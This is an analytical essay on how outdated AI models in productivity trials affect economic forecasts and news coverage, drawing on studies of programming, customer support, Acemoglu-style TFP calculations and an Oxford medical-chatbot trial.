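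Even on the newer figures, finished work rose by only about a third as much as lines of code. Much of the extra code was waiting for *code review*, in which a colleague reads a change and approves it or sends it back. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports did not rise, which suggests that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes, though Woodruff points out that the data don't cover outages.

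These results make it harder to tell whether an old study overstates or understates AI's current effect. Cui and colleagues found that programmers with the 2022–23 version of Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. As an estimate of AI's effect on finished software in 2026, that would be about twice the 13.7% that Chen and Stratton measured, even though the newer tools are far more capable. Part of the difference is because the 26% applies to people who used Copilot, whereas Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm that adopted a tool, including those who ignored it. The rest comes from counting pull requests, which still have to pass review, instead of finished software.

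### Code written and software released

Demirer and colleagues looked at the same problem with more than 100,000 individual programmers, using their public work on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have been using AI in private. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" write and edit code while the programmer supervises.

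| Outcome | Code completion (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Software releases | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents, which complete assigned tasks on their own, added another 34% to commits. Demirer and colleagues add the effects of all three kinds of tool and get 180% more commits and 30% more releases. Those totals are rough because the estimates come from different programmers in different years.

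The commit figures are much larger than Chen and Stratton's 20%. Demirer and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use the tools, and they averaged each person's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of programmers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Up to about a fifth of the agents' 109% increase might therefore have nothing to do with AI.

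The estimate for releases is the least reliable, because most programmers rarely release anything and the analysis had to leave out those with no earlier releases. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. The general pattern is better supported than any single number, since Chen and Stratton also found it using different data and a different method.

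Estimates of AI's effect on coding go out of date quickly because newer models change how much code people write. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits stabilized while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The earliest Copilot users, whose tool ran on the same model throughout the period studied, showed no such rise.

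After software is released, people still have to want it. Developers launched 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had no time to discover them.

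### Why a better model may not raise output

Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. If a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 12, an AI model that doubles its writing speed lets it write 20 changes but finish only 12, a gain of 20%. A newer model that triples the original speed adds nothing more, because the team can still review only 12.

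Real stages are less rigid than this. Demirer and colleagues therefore model each stage of software production as a mixture of the material coming from the stage before and the human effort at that stage. If AI multiplies the incoming material by A and the human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the incoming material, and σ is how easily more material can substitute for human effort. Plenty of code can largely replace careful review when σ is above 1, but every additional piece of code needs its own share of review when σ is close to 0. The code completion results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

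With these values, the 228% rise in lines of code becomes a 54% rise in the number of files changed, the next stage. After four more stages, it becomes a rise of about 9.1% in releases, close to the 10% observed. If the tool could write unlimited code, so that A goes to infinity in the formula, the gain in releases would be only about 9.5%. In this model, code completion had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing, so an experiment with a far better version would have found almost the same effect on releases.

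A tool increases releases more when it helps at a later stage. In the same formula, doubling pull requests, which come two stages before a release, raises releases by about 25%. This may be why agents do better than code completion. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests by far more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code, which suggests that they help directly with those stages.

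Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they fitted its two parameters to only five results. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people from coding to review. Such shifts let more of the gain from faster coding pass through review, though only until the firm runs short of people who can review. In those firms, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new employees need time to learn it.

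### When a better model removes the limit

A better model can reduce the reviewers' work if its code contains fewer mistakes. The team in the earlier example writes 20 changes a week but can review only 12. If a new model makes each change twice as quick to check, the team can review 24, so it finishes all 20. Its output rises by two thirds, even though the previous improvement in the model had no effect. When a later stage limits output, a steady yearly correction like the 8% from Merali's experiments can therefore be far too high for several years and then far too low.

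AI can also do some code review. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, more than one in five code reviews on the platform now involves an agent. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

A simulation in the same version compares two scenarios that differ only in the speed of human review. If review stays at its current pace, the firms' software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures are model projections, not forecasts to rely on.

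Woodruff worries that the second number, the time to approval, will tempt managers to cut checks. A firm can shorten that time by making code easier to understand, or by letting AI approve AI's work without anyone understanding it, and the two look the same in the firm's statistics until something breaks. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about the opposite reaction. After AI-written code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all such code, which makes the queue longer.

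### Does organisational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. Two of them had earlier described AI as a "normal" technology, in the way that electricity and the internet are, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

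Kapoor and colleagues think the limits can change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They complain that many people stop at that observation instead of asking how to make the trials quicker. On this view, a firm's results depend on how soon it reorganises its reviews, approvals and training, and a study of an older model may remain informative as long as those stay the same.

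They contrast their position with the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. A more modest reply, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that much of the reorganisation earlier tools required came from fitting AI into the middle of human work, and an agent that can do a whole task needs less reorganisation.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply a theoretical basis. It models production as a sequence of steps and lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain", which can make the gains from better AI non-linear. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each chain AI completes. If AI can do every step except the third, the person spends 100 minutes on the job: 20 checking the first two steps,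 60 doing the third and 20 checking the last two. Once AI can also do the third step, the person needs only one 20-minute check, which cuts their time by 80%.

Evidence from programming partly supports this reply. Autonomous agents raised the number of pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits, because they deliver the whole pull request. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect AI to ease more of the human bottlenecks as it improves. The switch to GPT-5 also shows that a supplier can give millions of people a newer model without any of them reorganising anything.

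The example with five steps assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one, but in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer after agents arrived. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily verified results, where AI has improved rapidly. In their first test of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Agents are therefore most likely to take over whole tasks when the results are easy to check, and the need to reorganise will last longest for work that is hard to check.

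If an AI agent answered customers directly, the customer-support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied would no longer have to train each worker. Even with a newer model, the company would still have to decide which customers the agent may answer, what the agent may promise them and who deals with its mistakes.

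## How do old results enter outsiders' estimates of AI progress?

Few outsiders who judge AI read the original trials. Most learn of the results from economic forecasts, which use a trial's estimate as one number in a formula, or from news reports, which summarize it in a sentence about AI. Both tend to leave out which model the researchers tested.

### A formula for ten years of growth

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in April 2024, estimates how much AI will add to TFP in the United States over ten years. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that when the cost of an activity falls slightly, TFP rises by the percentage fall times the activity's share of gross domestic product (GDP). For example, if restaurants make up 4% of GDP and their costs fall by 10%, TFP rises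 by 0.4%.

For AI, the calculation is

TFP gain = (share of tasks exposed to AI) × (share of those profitable to automate) × (labour cost saving) × (labour share)

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. The first two inputs together mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks, by value. The last two convert a saving on labour into a saving on the whole task. If labour makes up 53.5% of the cost, cutting it by 27% lowers the total by about 14%.

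Some writers instead quote 0.71%, the figure in the April 2024 draft, which differs only because the draft used a labour share of 57%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that the 0.71% is a total for the decade. It described a gain of 0.71 percentage points every year, which would be ten times as large, as plausible.

Acemoglu argued that even the small figure might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for smaller savings on those tasks lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55%. That adjustment is a judgement about what AI can do, and newer models could prove it wrong without another productivity experiment.

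### The evidence behind the inputs

The 27% saving is the average of two results described earlier, the 14% rise in output in an early draft of the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the 40% cut in time in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, explain that Acemoglu left out Peng and colleagues' result for programmers, a 55.8% cut in time, because the single task they tested was too narrow. The support workers' assistant ran on GPT-3, and the writers' ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had been on sale for 13 months when Acemoglu's draft circulated, so the saving was based on models already one to two generations behind.

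The average also mixes output per hour with time saved. Resolving 14% more chats an hour means spending 12% less time on each, so the average time saving across the two studies is 26%. The difference is trivial here but becomes serious when the gains are large.

The share of exposed tasks comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who estimated which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes these as tasks that GPT-4 could perform with scaffolding. This input therefore assumes a better model than the one used in either trial.

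The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied *computer vision* (software that interprets images), not language models. They estimated the share of tasks suited to computer vision in which an American firm would save money by using it at the costs of the time. In his formula, Acemoglu applies that share to AI in general and holds it constant for ten years.

### Bringing the saving up to date

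In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, a model released a year later went with about 8% less time per task. Three years of such progress, roughly the time from GPT-3.5 to the end of 2025, would leave

0.73 × 0.92³ ≈ 0.57

of the original task time. The saving rises from 27% to about 43%, and the ten-year TFP gain rises from 0.66% to about 1.06%. That is a 60% increase in the forecast, but it adds only 0.04 percentage points a year to growth.

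The 8% is uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation with both ends of its confidence interval. It also uses 18%, which would be the figure if time savings had sped up in step with Epoch AI's index. The last row shows the formula's limit.

| Yearly fall in task time | Saving after three years | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.66% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.69% |
| 8% | 43% | 1.06% |
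| 15% | 55% | 1.36% |
| 18% | 60% | 1.47% |
| Labour cost falls to zero | 100% | 2.5% |

A three-year correction updates the input only to the end of 2025, but the forecast runs to 2034. If task time kept falling by 8% a year for ten years, the saving would reach 68% and the TFP gain about 1.7%. As long as AI affects only 4.6% of tasks, the gain could not exceed 2.5%, even with experimental results from newer models.

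### Why Aghion and Bunel forecast ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Of those, profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
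| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

The saving accounts for a factor of only 1.5 in the tenfold difference. Aghion and Bunel kept Peng and colleagues' 55.8% and, for customer support, used the 25% gain that workers reached after a few months with the assistant. Averaged with Noy and Zhang's 40%, these give a saving of about 40%. The AI tools behind that average are just as old as those behind the 27%, so newer models explain none of the increase.

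The age of the models doesn't explain the threefold difference in exposure either, since both estimates date from 2023. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated separate tasks. A third 2023 source, which also rated tasks, put the share at 18.5%.

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year to productivity growth, using the lowest and highest input values they consider reasonable. They also make a separate estimate that doesn't use AI experiments. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 points a year, and if it resembles the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the gain is 0.8. This second estimate doesn't depend on the age of the tested models, though a historical analogy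 can be wrong for many other reasons.

### Profitability and exposure also depend on the model

Aghion and Bunel's main objection to the 23% is that holding it constant assumes AI won't get any cheaper for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves estimated that the profitable share would rise to about 50% within a decade if costs fall by about 22% a year, in line with one estimate of the trend in computing, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. With the corrected saving of 43%, those shares give TFP gains of about 2.3% and 3.7%. Cheaper AI could change the forecast more than any plausible correction to the time savings.

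These shares still refer to computer vision, and costs may be quite different for a firm that rents a general language model and uses it for many tasks. Merali drops this input altogether, on the grounds that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. But the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied also had to pay people to review the extra code, and automating a task is profitable only if the saving covers that cost too.

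These choices greatly affect the forecast. Merali's own version puts the productivity gain at about 20% over ten years, some 30 times Acemoglu's figure. It starts from the 81% rise in earnings per minute in the experiment and adds five years of progress at 8% a year to estimate that workers become 175% more productive. It then multiplies 1.75 by 19.9% exposure and a labour share of 57%.

Much of that difference comes from the units. A worker who is 175% more productive produces 2.75 times as much per hour, and so saves 64% of the time on each task. The formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. With 64% in the formula, the gain is 7.2%, and with the 23% restored it is 1.7%. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so these figures are approximate, but most of the difference between 0.66% and 20% clearly doesn't come from better models.

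Exposure, the estimate of which tasks AI can help with, depends most directly on the model. Goldman Sachs's March 2023 forecast explicitly assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). A model that can handle level 5 increases the share of the economy counted as exposed. An experiment on customer support or writing can't detect this increase, because researchers choose tasks that AI can already do at the time.

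### The same saving in newer forecasts

Cunningham's review of 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025 shows how widely forecasters have reused the early inputs. An April 2025 forecast for Europe by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used Acemoglu's figures of 19.9% exposure, 23% adoption and a 27% saving. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from September 2025, doubled the exposure to 40% of labour income but kept the 23% adoption figure from computer vision. In February 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* still cited the bound of 0.66%, though it called the estimate deliberately conservative.

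By then there was also a different way to present the uncertainty. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe three possible paths to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. To a first approximation, their TFP gain is

(share of tasks AI can affect) × (share of cases where people use it) × (gain per case) × (labour share)

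The gain is the fall in the logarithm of cost, so a gain of 0.30 means a saving of 1 − e^(−0.30), or 26%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases where people use it, 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per case, 2030 (logs) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

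GDP rises by more than TFP because higher returns attract more capital.

Korinek and colleagues start with gains of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 for 2026, based on field trials, including the customer-support study, and on evidence from leading firms. They note that an estimate from people's conversations with Claude is about four times as large, at 1.6, or 80% less time. Conversation logs have no comparison group, which is a reason to prefer the trials, but the trials used older models. In the modest scenario, the gain stays at 0.30 until 2030, so the time saved in that year is 26%, almost exactly the figure Acemoglu took from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

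Merali's 8% yearly trend raises the logarithmic gain by 0.083 a year. Korinek and colleagues assume no increase in their modest scenario, 0.028 a year in the substantial one and 0.10 in the extreme one. Merali's estimate, which earlier looked too low for programming, is therefore close to their extreme scenario. If the gain in the modest scenario grew at Merali's rate from mid-2026, the TFP gain by 2030 would roughly double, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

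The next table lists the saving per task in six forecasts that state one.

| Forecast | Date | Saving per affected task | Productivity gain (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 27% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 40% | 0.68 |
| OECD, United States | December 2024 | 30% | 0.25–0.6 |
| IMF, Europe | April 2025 | 27% | 0.2 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | 25%, later 40% | 0.15 |
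| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | 26% to 55% in 2030 | 0.12–2.1 |

The lower savings in the table barely changed in two and a half years, while the frontier rose by about 40 ECI points. But the savings explain little of the disagreement between the forecasts. Cunningham also summarises an optimistic essay from May 2023 in which Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. They multiply this by cognitive work's 60% share of the economy to get an 18% rise in output. Acemoglu starts from nearly the same gain per task but gets less than a twentieth of that rise, because AI affects a much smaller share of the economy in his calculation.

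*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, that the formula leaves out the most important channels through which AI could affect the economy. One such channel may be faster research, which Aghion and Bunel also exclude from their figure. Korinek and colleagues include it and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical work. They call this a probable lower bound. A new trial with office workers would not settle this disagreement.

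### A study of health advice in the news

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* is a clear example of old results reaching outsiders through the press. In this trial of large language models (LLMs), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford measured how well members of the public handled invented medical cases. The trial studied people using AI, but it wasn't a productivity experiment.

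Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

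| | Models given the full case | People using the models | People without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Odds 1.76 times as high as with a model |
| Chose the right response | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

GPT-4o was three months old and close to the frontier when the experiment began in August 2024. Bean and colleagues chose it because it was the model the public was most likely to use. They finished collecting data in October 2024 and submitted the paper almost seven months later, and *Nature Medicine* took another nine months to accept and publish it. By 9 February 2026, the model was 21 months old and more than 20 ECI points behind the frontier. Its age matched the median for the medical trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' audit.

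The New York Times covered the study that day in *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (Rosenbluth, 2026). The headline used the present tense and referred to chatbots in general, but the article, as reprinted in The Star (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026), said that the tested chatbots probably differed from current ones. It also quoted OpenAI's reply that the company had retired the tested model and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions.

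The generalisation came from the study's own publicity, not from journalists. Bean and colleagues concluded that "none of the tested language models were ready" for direct patient care. The press release from Nature Asia (2026) turned this into a conclusion about "current LLMs". The University of Oxford (2026) quoted Bean as saying that dealing with people is a challenge "even for top LLMs", and the research group wrote on its own page about the study that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". A reporter working from these sources would have had little reason to think that the models' age mattered.

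Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, objected that the study covered only those three models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* took up the criticism within a week, noting that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2 and that few people use Command R+. It also cited a study of AI therapy that tested GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

Bean and colleagues anticipated the objection. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance and expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks. But they doubt that real users will benefit to the same extent, because the models they tested could already give the right answers. The failures arose in conversation, where people left out important symptoms. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and people then often failed to pick it out from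 the other suggestions.

Newer models may well fix the first of those failures. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Better questions might lead a model to suggest a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. If people still passed on about half of those suggestions, roughly 48% of people would name a relevant condition, which would only match the group that had no chatbot. To do better than a search engine, a newer model would also have to make its correct suggestions easier to recognise, for example by offering fewer wrong ones. In the study, only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

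Roose's criticism is therefore a good reason not to read the headlines as descriptions of the AI of 2026, but it is a weaker objection to the study's finding that a model's medical knowledge doesn't reliably reach the person asking. Science News quotes the senior author, Adam Mahdi, as saying that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it," yet attributes the failure to the chatbots in its headline, *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

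### What economists and forecasters rely on

The best survey suggests that economists' caution has sources other than old results, though they might absorb some of those results from forecasts and headlines like these. Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public about AI's effects on the American economy.

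On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% in every group, half a percentage point above the typical medium-run forecast from governments and the private sector.

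Economists justified staying near the historical trend by citing past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, limits on infrastructure and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. Karger and colleagues' summary doesn't mention experiments on how much AI speeds up a task. Such experiments may still have shaped respondents' views on adoption, but the stated reasons would apply equally to new and old models.

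The survey also asked people to assume the rapid scenario, which removes most of the effect of outdated beliefs about what AI can do. Even then, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Karger and colleagues found that more of the experts' disagreement came from different views of AI's economic effects than from different expectations about AI itself. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

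The published forecasts give each side some support. The highest on Cunningham's list, growth of 18% or 30% a year, come from models that assume AI will eventually automate most or all work. They differ from the rest in their assumptions about what AI will become. The lower forecasts, from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to Goldman Sachs's 1.5, differ mostly in how much of the economy they assume AI will reach. Evidence from newer AI models also bears on that share, mainly through the range of tasks AI can do and the cost of using it, and only slightly through the minutes saved on tasks that GPT-3.5 could already help with.

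## Does the lag make outsiders too pessimistic, and by how much?

Outsiders' forecasts differ for many reasons that have nothing to do with old models, but the lag could still push them in one direction. The argument that it makes outsiders too pessimistic needs four premises:

1. Readers take a result from an old model as a statement about present AI.
2. A newer model would have given a larger benefit.
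3. Readers don't already allow for that.
4. No error in the opposite direction cancels it.

Suppose a trial reports that AI saves a certain share of the time on a task. Let b be the amount by which that figure exceeds what the tested model saves in ordinary work, g the extra saving a current model would give, and a whatever the reader adds to allow for progress. Then

reader's error = a + b − g

and the reader is too pessimistic only if g is larger than a and b together. For example, a trial reports a saving of 30%, but the tested model saves only 20% in ordinary work and a current model would save 28%. A reader who believes the 30% and adds nothing is 2 points too optimistic, even though the model is out of date.

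### Do readers take old results as present ones?

About half of the abstracts in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and many readers probably take such wording at face value. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people interpret *generics*, which are statements about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most" (for example, "statins reduce cardiovascular events"). Laypeople judged such statements to be more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. Officials and journalists may therefore read a conclusion more broadly than the researcher meant it.

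Tense matters too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) explains that a result in the past tense refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to today. "GPT-4 cut the time for four legal tasks by 22%" gives a reader some reason to ask about newer models, but "AI speeds up legal work by 22%" doesn't.

This evidence is about how broadly people apply a finding, not how long they expect it to hold. Someone can believe that AI in general fails at diagnosis and still expect next year's models to succeed. The premise is therefore plausible for general readers but less certain for economists, who are more likely to check which model a study used. Even so, several economic forecasts continued for years to use the savings measured with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

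### Would a newer model have given a larger benefit?

The best evidence that the lag would make outsiders too pessimistic comes from experiments that compared models directly. In the two largest, people took about 8% to 10% less time to finish tasks for each year of model progress, though the 8% figure is uncertain. Programmers' tools seem to have improved faster.

Gringras and Salahshoor tried a different approach. If old models were to blame for discouraging results, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions. They registered that prediction in advance and checked it on 12,660 papers with a regression that is, in outline,

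gap to the frontier = conclusion (negative or positive) + field + year + field × year + journal effect + error

The papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 ECI points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval between 0.79 points closer and 0.20 points further away. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval is between about three weeks closer and five days further away. Without the journal effect, the negative papers were 0.77 points closer. Neither estimate is evidence that researchers reach negative conclusions because they use unusually old models.

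The regression doesn't show that newer models would have left the results unchanged, because positive findings from old models may be understated too. Suppose one team finds that a model answers 40% of a set of medical questions and calls it unfit for use, while another finds that the same model answers 75% of an easier set and calls it promising. A newer model might score 65% and 95%. Both papers would then understate present AI by 20 points or more, but the regression would find no difference between them, because both tested the same model.

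The choice of tasks could also hide an effect of model age. Researchers rarely test a model on questions it is certain to get right. If they set harder problems as models improve, about the same share of papers may reach negative conclusions every year. Because the audit covers only tests of models working alone, even a clear result would not have shown what happens when people work with them.

*Meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many studies, show no growth in the average benefit. To compare studies that measure different outcomes, researchers often use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If insurance staff with an AI assistant settle one more claim an hour than colleagues without one, and the standard deviation is two claims, g is 0.5.

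*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people without it, with an effect size (g) of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). The same researchers' 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programming productivity published from 2022 to 2025 and found a g of 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58). As Maier and colleagues added studies in order of publication, the average settled near that value. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

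That conclusion is too strong. A running average responds slowly to change. If ten studies average 0.3 and the next four average 0.6, the overall average reaches only 0.39. Publication year is also a poor guide to a model's age, since a paper from 2025 may describe a tool from 2022. The comparison between the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues also doesn't hold the task fixed, and people now try AI on harder work.

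Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people more on tasks where the AI alone outperformed the people alone, which fits the premise better. The benefit should grow as models overtake people on more tasks, although this pattern comes from comparing different experiments and may have other causes. People also didn't capture all of the AI's advantage. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working separately (g = −0.35). A newer model would thus probably have helped people more in most studies, but by less than the model itself improved.

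### Do readers already allow for progress?

Past forecasts suggest that people expect AI to improve, but often by too little. In a large forecasting tournament on existential risks, participants underestimated how well language models would score on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, underestimated progress more than the subject experts did.

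The institute also runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In April and May 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was nearly all of the increase the experts expected over eight months.

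Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 in an AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey partly tracks the view that automating AI research will cause a surge in capabilities, so its participants may follow AI more closely than most outsiders do. Economists and machine-learning experts were both far too optimistic about AI when METR asked them to predict the result of its first trial with programmers.

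Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how well models will score, but they have not always underestimated how much the models will help people at work. Neither kind of record shows how much of the error came from reading old studies.

No published study appears to have measured how readers' forecasts change when someone makes the age of the tested model clear. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could divide 1,200 economists, officials and journalists at random into four groups of 300:

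- one group reads a summary of a real trial that refers only to "AI";
- one reads the same summary with the model's name and the date of the test;
- one also learns how far the frontier has moved since then;
- one reads no summary.

Everyone would then estimate how well the best current model would perform on the same task, how much AI now changes output in that job, and how much it will add to productivity growth over the next ten years. If the estimates of AI's current effect on output had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be √(20²/300 + 20²/300) ≈ 1.6 points, small enough to detect a 5-point difference in most cases.

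Differences between the groups would show how much information about the model changes people's views. To find out whether their views change enough, the researchers would have to repeat the original trial with a current model. They should also use at least one trial with a large gain and one with a disappointing result, because readers may be quicker to blame an old model for a failure than to assume that a newer model would increase a gain.

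### What makes field studies too optimistic?

Becker and colleagues cite three early experiments in which programmers used AI on set tasks. In two, AI saved 56% and 21% of the time, and in the third, programmers met a task's requirements at a 65% higher rate. Adjusting the 56% for two years of progress at 8% a year would give a saving of 63%. But in Becker and colleagues' own trial, which used newer models on real work, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Correcting only for the model's age would have moved a reader's estimate further from this result, because the type of work mattered more than the model.

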